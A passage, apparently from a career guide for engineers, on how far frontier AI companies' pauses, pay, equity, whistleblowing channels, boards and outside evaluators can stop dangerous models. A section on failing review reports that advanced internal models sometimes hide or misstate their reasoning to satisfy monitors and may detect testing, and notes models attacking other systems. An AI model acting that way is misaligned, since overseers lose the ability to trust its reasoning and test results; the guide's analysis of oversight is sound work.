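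In November, Anthropic announced several restrictions at once, and some reports ran them together. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release. The passage of Amodei's essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, applies the six weeks to pretraining. There were four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
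| Pretraining delay | The next model, from November to January | After at least six weeks, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When the classifiers that detect misuse are good enough |
| Limit on internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | After further testing and stronger controls |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research that improves its successors | 14 days after training |

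Training has not stopped altogether. According to the TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. If it made up a third, the lost time would fall from six weeks to four.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to have time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. This is more encouraging than OpenAI's first pause because Anthropic acted before anything had visibly gone wrong.

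One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would now use the chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause was real without knowing the original training schedule.

Anthropic's staffing changes make it less likely that the pause was only a scheduling gap between two runs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company waiting to start its next run would have little reason to reassign so many people.

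The delay had no obvious financial cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, so the rise doesn't prove investors welcomed the delay, but they clearly didn't punish it much. The bigger loss is probably six weeks of progress in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

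### When a hold cancels an engineer's work

Some holds cancel the acceleration from a capabilities job, and others only postpone it. Suppose a model is ready on day *T* and its safeguards are ready on day *S*. If the company waits for the safeguards, use begins on the later of the two days:

start = max(*T*, *S*)

If the model is ready on day 100 and the safeguards on day 130, an engineer who gets the model ready two days sooner changes nothing, because use still begins on day 130. A hold of fixed length, *D*, works differently:

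start = *T* + *D*

With a six-week hold, the model that was ready on day 100 comes into use on day 142. If the engineer gets it ready on day 98, it comes into use on day 140. The hold delays the danger by six weeks, but her work still brings it forward by two days.

The lengths of OpenAI's hold on its large run and Anthropic's release pause depend mainly on safeguards, so if an engineer speeds up capabilities work, these pauses can offset some of the time saved. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period can't do this because its length is fixed. The pretraining delay is partly fixed, with a minimum length that can be extended.

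A hold also affects only the activity it covers, so if a company delays release but not internal use, its staff can use the model to build the next one straight away. A hold on training can directly lower *a*, the number of days by which a job brings dangerous capability forward, but a hold on release may barely change it. An engineer should therefore give much more weight to a company's record of stopping training than to its record of delaying products.

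The waiting period is meant to address this problem by limiting what researchers can do with a new model, but it is short. If a new frontier model normally arrived every 120 days, an extra 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent at most. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require would lengthen it by up to 50 to 75 per cent. The real effects would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model while they waited. The effects also depend heavily on whether the company counts ordinary coding by the new model as research that improves its successors.

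### Signs that review is failing

Rushed testing often shows up in the dates. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning, which might be enough time if the testers had the final version for most of it. But two days before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it was still running a new wave of attacks on Astra's safeguards. That could have been routine extra checking. It would be more worrying if a company released a model before it had the required test results, or based its report on an earlier version.

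Freedman expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. Reviewers can do little about either, so it helps if the company sets a launch date only after deciding how much testing it needs.

The rules can also change as a model approaches a threshold, as Anthropic's did in February. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its rules 11 days after it first warned that Astra might be Critical. A company may change its rules because a new model showed that the old ones were too weak, and OpenAI's first changes did add requirements. Readers can check whether a change strengthened or weakened the rules by applying the old and new versions to the same model and comparing the requirements.

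Tests that can't rule out danger are harder to spot, because their results may look excellent. A model that tries to cheat on 3 per cent of tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of making no attempts in 100 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), yet it would make about 300 attempts over 10,000 similar tasks. More trials would narrow the range of plausible rates, but only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use.

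That assumption is becoming weaker. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy monitors. If this is right, a reviewer who relies on a model's written reasoning may approve a dangerous model in good faith. A warning sign is a report that cites the absence of bad behaviour in tests as proof of safety without addressing whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

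Internal use can escape review even at a company that is careful about releases. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would reduce misuse by customers, but staff could still use the models to speed up research, and the models could still attack other computer systems, as OpenAI's did in July. Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

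An applicant can ask when staff began using the company's latest model and when someone outside the team that built it first assessed the risks. If staff began using it weeks before that assessment, the review could not have protected anyone during those weeks. The applicant can also ask who on call on a given night could stop a training run without permission from the person running it.

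## Checking pay, equity, computing power and freedom to object

An engineer with the authority to stop a training run may choose not to use it. If she stops a run and is wrong about the danger, she wastes expensive computing time and annoys the colleagues who will write her next performance review. Even if she is right, most of the people who benefit will never hear of her. Several colleagues have probably seen the same odd result, so she can also hope that one of them will speak first.

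This can lower every part of the holding probability. People who expect to get into trouble for raising a problem are less likely to look for problems, act on the ones they find, or stand by their decisions when a manager objects.

### Rewards for what is easy to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs like this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides her effort between several tasks, and the employer can reward only the results it can measure. A strong reward for an easily measured task draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. The employer may then do better to pay a flat salary, even though it gets less of the measurable work.

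Suppose the employer can't measure the second task at all. Leaving aside the cost to the employee of having an uncertain income, their result for the best bonus on an extra hour of the measured task is

bonus = *V* − *c* × *U*

Here *V* is what that hour is worth to the employer, *U* is what an hour of the unmeasured task is worth, and *c* is how many hours of the unmeasured task the employee drops for each extra hour of the measured one.

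In a hypothetical example, an engineer's bonus depends on benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models, and she gets nothing for reporting problems. An extra hour on benchmarks is worth $300 to the company. An hour spent checking training runs for strange behaviour has a 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would cost the company $50,000, so it is worth $1,000. If each extra benchmark hour displaces 0.1 hours of checking, the company loses $100 of checking, and the best bonus for that hour is $200. If it displaces 0.3 hours, the best bonus is zero because the lost checking is worth as much as the benchmark work.

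Suppose the company pays a large bonus anyway, and she moves the five hours a week she used to spend on checking to benchmarks. The company gains $1,500 of benchmark work and loses $5,000 of checking, but her measured performance improves.

The company's own interests can also lead it to set the bonus too high. If half the cost of a flaw falls on outsiders, the company values an hour of checking at only $500. With 0.3 hours displaced, it would pay a bonus of $150, even though no bonus would be best for the company and outsiders combined. Nearly all the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so this gap could be very large.

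Paying for each reported problem is only a partial fix, because a researcher could file many trivial reports. Holmström and Milgrom also consider splitting the tasks between different people, which frontier developers partly do by having separate safety teams. But the person running an experiment is often the first to see something odd in it, so capabilities staff can't leave all the checking to others.

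### Promotion and pay

Outsiders rarely see how a frontier developer decides on promotions, but an applicant can ask what the last three people promoted on the team had achieved, whether the company has ever promoted someone soon after they delayed a launch, and what happened to the last person who raised a false alarm. If the manager can't think of any false alarms, it may be because nobody on the team dares to raise an alarm.

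Microsoft has tried tying pay to security. After Chinese hackers read American officials' email in 2023, a government review found the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. The company changed much of its security work around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the bonuses contributed to any improvement.

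A safety bonus can also reward the wrong thing. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven people. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 and told shareholders that it had been the company's best year ever for safety, because its measures gave heavy weight to how often accidents happened. An AI company that rewarded teams for having few reported incidents could make the same mistake, and would also discourage people from reporting incidents.

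Anthropic used a different kind of incentive in the summer of 2026, when product teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their usual work. This seems harder to game than a bonus if someone outside the team decides whether the team has met the criteria. It also affects engineers who care more about their projects than about money.

### What shares make staff want

Shares probably influence employees at these companies more than bonuses do. 80,000 Hours describes pay that is high enough to make leaving difficult and that often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years. Some employees therefore stay longer than they think they should, an effect known as golden handcuffs.

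*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026. In August, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The valuation at the previous sale, in October 2025, was $500 billion. Part of the rise came from new investors' money, so the share price rose proportionally less than the valuation, but employees who waited to sell still gained a lot.

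Anthropic's staff may have drawn the same lesson. Earlier in 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted to buy. One possible reason, according to 金融界, is that some employees expected a better price after the company went public.

Anthropic listed on November 18 at an offer price of $83. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former staff, directors and other insiders who weren't founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Further batches of several hundred million shares, some presumably held by staff, can be sold from December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2.

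Those dates overlap with Anthropic's pretraining delay, which runs from November to January. Suppose an employee has 50,000 shares that she can first sell in January. At the closing price on November 20, they were worth $4.4 million, and a 10 per cent fall would cost her about $440,000. If she found a serious problem in December, she would have a strong financial reason to hope that dealing with it could be put off until she had sold her shares.

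Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, so investors don't necessarily punish caution. But in the passage of the announcement that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Investors might react very differently to a pause that followed the discovery of something dangerous.

Owning shares gives staff some reason to prevent disasters, because a disaster could ruin the company. But a share can't fall below zero, however many people are hurt. A decision might have a 99 per cent chance of raising the share price by 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. On average, shareholders would gain about 4 per cent (0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04), so someone who thought only about her shares would go ahead.

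At Anthropic, the share price may also depend on the kind of progress that a halt would delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but it announced the pretraining delay within about a month, so he seems to have been too pessimistic on that point.

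Share sales can help because an employee who has already sold enough to live on can afford to resign. But OpenAI's staff still depend on the company for most of their chances to sell. 李 reported in *IPO前再套现* that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Nolan reported in September that the date had slipped towards 2027.

An applicant should ask when the shares vest, meaning when she would fully own them, and whether she could still sell them if she left and criticised the company. Selling them in regular, pre-arranged batches would also reduce the temptation to keep quiet just before any one date.

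### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total was growing quickly. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would be only about 2 per cent of it after two years.

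The team apparently never got even that. Fortune reported in May 2024 that it had never received anything close to its fifth, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months after disbanding the team, OpenAI still had no public figures that would have let an outsider check the promise.

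The several-task problem applies to the company as well as to the engineer. A better product brings in revenue within weeks, while a year of alignment research may produce nothing that a manager can measure. Chips are also scarce, so any that safety researchers use can't be used for capabilities experiments.

Spending on OpenAI's newer monitoring system rises automatically as capabilities staff do more, so the system is harder to underfund unnoticed than one with a fixed allowance. But monitoring detects bad behaviour without showing how to train a model that behaves well, so it can't replace the research that Superalignment was meant to do.

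Anthropic's recent changes mostly concern staffing. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the company is reassigning engineers to safety and replacing outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. The reassigned engineers will also need computing power, so an applicant should ask what share of it went to safety research last quarter and who could take it away in the month before a launch.

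### What leaving staff could say

Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. 80,000 Hours explains that the terms also barred signatories from acknowledging that the agreements existed. An applicant who noticed that former staff rarely complained could not have known why.

Employees had an incentive to sign because they could lose their shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in 2024, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Vox, which broke the story that May, also reported that OpenAI's documents let it exclude former employees from share sales. A former employee could therefore keep her shares but be unable to sell them.

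OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Its August 2026 buyback included former employees. These are improvements, but 80,000 Hours warns that a frontier developer could still find other ways to pressure people who leave.

Anthropic has had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some earlier exit agreements containing a non-disparagement clause had been unclear about whether departing staff could disclose it. He said that anyone could now disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce such a clause against people raising safety concerns.

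Before accepting an offer, an applicant can ask to see the exit agreement as well as the employment contract. If the company refuses, that is useful to know when deciding whether to join.

### Objecting from inside Anthropic

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received a Slack message saying that senior safety staff were worried. They thought that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create biological weapons. Anthropic released the model later that month. The episode is good evidence that senior safety staff could get a warning to the chief executive quickly, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a junior engineer who objected, or to someone who kept objecting after Amodei had decided.

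For people who don't want to message the chief executive, Anthropic has a formal policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published this in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes how it works:

- Employees and board members can use it, and apparently also research partners and outside evaluators.
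- They can report anonymously through a website run by another company, NAVEX.
- Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer's own behaviour.
- Anthropic treats such reports as protected from retaliation and says it will monitor and review how well the policy works.

A person can use the website from a private device, even after leaving the company, and can log back in to answer questions without giving a name.

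The weakest point is who receives the reports. When Anthropic published the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. The officer also decides, with the chief executive, whether a model is safe enough to release, so a complaint that a release broke the rules could go to someone who had approved it. Complaints about the officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Even if everyone involved is honest, this is a poor way to investigate the company's leaders.

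The policy is also narrow, covering only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Unpublished policies deal with other misconduct. The Responsible Scaling Policy has required less since February 2026, so fewer actions breach it. An engineer who believes that a new model is far too dangerous, but that the company followed its own procedure in releasing it, has no noncompliance to report.

Most companies had published even less. By AIWI's count, four of the six major developers had not published their whistleblowing policies in full: Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after that year's scandals. AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July 2025 and credits Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator.

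A written policy doesn't make reporting safe, and AIWI notes that many employees learn too late that their company has a reporting system. It also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people who report financial misconduct. In 75 per cent of successful cases in 2021, the person had first reported the problem internally. Of the retaliation cases the commission documented, 95 per cent involved people who had first reported internally.

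The second figure is the share of retaliation that falls on people who report internally, not the share of those people who suffer it. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers report internally first, and 95 per cent of the retaliation falls on them, they are about six times as likely to suffer it as the others. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe different groups of people. Part of the reason for the difference in risk may be that an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about. This makes anonymity valuable, but on a small team the details of a report can easily reveal who wrote it.

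Anthropic could make its reporting channel more convincing by publishing how many reports it receives, what share are anonymous and how it responded to the reports. According to AIWI, no AI company publishes such figures regularly, although Anthropic has informally given some to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### The July 2026 statement

Employees can also pressure a company collectively. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. But the employees used their power to overrule the board, whose job was to check management, and Altman's departure had put in doubt a large share sale that many of them were expecting.

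Anthropic has given employees other than the co-founders a small formal role through a class of shares that has no financial value but carries votes on certain limited matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so here too, staff could end up weakening a check on the company.

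The largest collective action on safety so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies released on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

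The statement doesn't call for anyone to slow down yet, or include any demands on the signatories' own employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and the signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's two most senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen. A junior engineer therefore took little risk by adding her name, so her signature is weak evidence of whether she would oppose her managers.

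Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Developers' actions after the statement were mixed. On August 28, a month later, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, Nolan reports. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In November, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, and OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to Deutscher.

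The statement may have helped by showing executives how many of their staff would support a delay. But news of the Hugging Face attack and of Anthropic's own incidents came out at about the same time, and either could have led to the same decisions. The government has done less than the signatories asked. Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't provide a way to slow developers down.

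### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026, several researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week of one another (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, February 16, 2026). On February 24, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to stop. The two events may be unrelated, but the departures didn't prevent the change.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September looks more effective, since Amodei published a call for a slowdown within a week. But Amodei gave other reasons for the call, and according to ABC13 Houston's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic had already said that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The resignation may have affected the timing of the call more than the decision to make it.

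His resignation also tested whether staff who stayed could speak freely. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, both publicly agreed with him about the danger. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that researchers still have no reliable way to align these systems. Managers at most companies probably wouldn't say this about their own product days after a colleague quit. But both men lead safety teams, so a capabilities engineer can't be sure of the same tolerance.

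Departing employees had their clearest success in 2024, when OpenAI ended its non-disparagement terms. The demand to end them was specific, easy for the company to meet and easy for outsiders to check. A demand to train more slowly is none of these, and 80,000 Hours expects that in many cases complaining or resigning will make no difference or even backfire.

### Who stays

A resignation also removes someone who might have objected next time. Suppose 30 per cent of a company's staff are seriously worried about its work, and nobody changes their mind. Each year, 20 per cent of the worried employees and 10 per cent of the others leave, and their replacements are as likely to be worried as the staff who remain. After five years, only about 19 per cent of the staff are worried.

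Some of the advisers 80,000 Hours consulted warned against joining a frontier developer because colleagues might shift a new employee's views through social influence instead of good arguments. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks.

Marks writes that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which counts against the simplest version of this worry. Hubinger puts the danger at more than 10 per cent, above the 5 per cent that the typical machine learning researcher gave for extinction or something similarly bad in a 2022 AI Impacts survey. Long service at Anthropic doesn't seem to have made its safety leaders complacent. OpenAI may be different, since Coxon, who worked at both companies, wrote that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

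But people can stay worried and still come to accept more risk. Marks says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee who accepts those reasons this year can easily accept them for a more dangerous model next year. To detect this change, it would be better to ask colleagues what the company would have to do for them to leave, and whether their answer has changed since they joined. Asking for their probability of doom would not reveal it.

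Some employees guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them quit. One who joined Anthropic in 2021, commenting in the discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, has written down such conditions. The method works best if the conditions describe events that are easy to recognise, such as the company releasing a model over its safety team's written objection. Giving a copy to a friend outside the company also makes it harder to change the conditions later without noticing.

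## Checking boards, auditors and outside evaluators

An engineer who objects still needs somebody more powerful to agree with her. Boards, auditors and outside evaluators could be that somebody, if management doesn't control them. Four questions help to judge any of them:

1. What can it see?
2. What can it stop?
3. Who appoints and pays it?
4. Has it ever used its power?

| Overseer | Sees | Can stop | Appointed and paid by | Known use of power |
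|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Safety procedures and company board meetings | A model's release | Foundation directors choose their successors | Dismissed the chief executive in 2023, then took him back |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Certain major actions, in advance | Nothing directly, but it can replace most of the board | Trustees choose their successors | Has appointed directors |
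| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Nothing | The company, ideally through independent directors | No known case on AI safety |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | What Anthropic agrees to show | Nothing | Invited by Anthropic, takes no payment | Has publicly disagreed with Anthropic |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the formal right to do. A nonprofit controlled the company, the nonprofit's board chose its own members, and investors had no seats. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did.

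The board had six members: Altman, chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outside members voted Altman out, removed Brockman as chair and gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and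 was joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

This case bears on the holding probability because the board saw what it believed was a problem and decided to act, but its decision didn't last. Nobody had to challenge the board's legal authority, because OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff. Microsoft could employ them, so the board risked being left in control of very little.

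Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. A board that delayed one model and published its reasons would probably meet less resistance than one that dismissed a popular leader and barely explained why.

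The old board also had trouble seeing what the company was doing. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would mean they couldn't have reviewed its risks beforehand, whatever powers they had.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26 per cent of the company and could appoint and remove all of the company's directors. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so many of them would be overseeing themselves.

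The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the more specific check. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend the company's board meetings and see its information. The terms also required the company's directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security.

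This power is stronger on paper than any evaluator's, and probably stronger than the 2023 board's, because the committee can stop one product without dismissing anyone. But the agreement spells out a power to halt releases, and using it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal tests. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to know in time that the tests needed safety measures and use its broader power to require them.

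We also don't know whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether it had halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. OpenAI could publish the number of times the committee has delayed a model, which wouldn't reveal anything about the model itself. Until it does, an applicant shouldn't raise *q* much because of the committee.

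### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid OpenAI's problem by separating the power to choose directors from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold Class T shares, which have no economic value but let them elect and remove certain directors. According to Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing, those directors make up a majority of the authorised seats on the board.

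A body with the right to fill most of a board's seats may still lack a majority of votes if one of its seats is empty. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held each seat shortly before the listing. The trust had four of the seven, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust, two chosen by ordinary shareholders (Dario and Daniela Amodei) and one chosen by investors. If the board split three against three, the chief executive could break the tie, provided he had no conflict of interest. For about five months, then, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others, though the trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

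The trust can't block a model. It can replace directors, who can then overrule or replace the chief executive, but this is slow if a dangerous training run starts next week. The trust gets advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Neither covers the ordinary decision to train or use a more dangerous model. The trust normally hears about that decision afterwards, though it can demand an outside review.

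The listing changed who could resist the trust. Anthropic's seven co-founders now control a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders, which removes some of the pressure that brought Altman back. But the share also makes the founders much harder to overrule. One of them is the chief executive, and another is the president and chairs the board.

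Anthropic's original description of the trust included "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critical post, complained that the company had not published the details, so nobody outside could tell how large those majorities had to be. loops was still asking for the trust agreement in October 2026. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board in 2023, but Anthropic's staff would have a formal route if Mowshowitz is right that they and the founders can together overrule the trust.

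Before the listing, the trust had appointed three directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. They have plenty of experience running large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry can't sell a product until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe, but none of them is an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but considers it a body for good governance more than for AI safety, and the appointments support that view.

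The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or reversed a decision about a model, though it may have had no reason to. Still, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to stop while the trust was in place, so the trustees either agreed with the change or did not prevent it.

### Internal audit

Directors depend on management for most of what they know. Internal auditors, employees who check whether the company's controls work, can reduce that dependence because they report to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. Jonas Schuett's *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that AI developers should have such a team, partly because boards may otherwise get an incomplete picture of the risks.

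The best-known success comes from accounting. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, found about $3.8 billion of expenses wrongly recorded as investments. The finance chief, who was behind the fraud, asked her to postpone the work. Her team carried on and took the evidence to the head of the board's audit committee. Cooper reported to the finance chief on some matters, so she needed direct access to the board.

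An internal auditor at a frontier developer could check whether monitoring covered every training run it was supposed to, or whether testers received the strongest version of a model. She would have access to the logs without negotiating for it. But she couldn't stop a training run, and the company would pay her salary. If the chief executive can dismiss her or set her bonus, the board should expect her to be cautious about what she looks for and reports.

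Stock exchange rules don't ensure that anyone audits an AI developer's safety framework. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list, dropped a similar proposal in 2013. Internal audit teams also usually concentrate on financial controls. A job applicant should ask whether anyone audits the safety framework, and whether that person meets the independent directors without management present.

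Anthropic has tried an unusual version of this check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model judged the section it reviewed largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports", and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment.

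Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms. A model can read far more records than a person can, so its review could become a useful first check. It can't replace a human auditor's, though, because the report is meant to detect misalignment, and a misaligned model might leave out evidence against itself.

### What Anthropic promised in September

In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. He wanted them to verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

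A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings.

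That is quick progress on a promise that would have been easy to leave vague, but the choice of evaluators is less convincing. Anthropic's own criteria include independence, meaning that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, a consulting firm, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 under which it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. That gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company whose safety it is examining.

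METR's terms varied a good deal over the autumn, and readers of its work need to know which terms applied:

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR used | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| October 20 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The company's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
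| November 5 | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

The first two rows are based on METR (2026) and the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote before the new access began and expected future terms to differ. The November terms are better for the public because readers at least learn that something is missing.

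### What METR said of the risk reports

In May, before it had anyone working at Anthropic's offices, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

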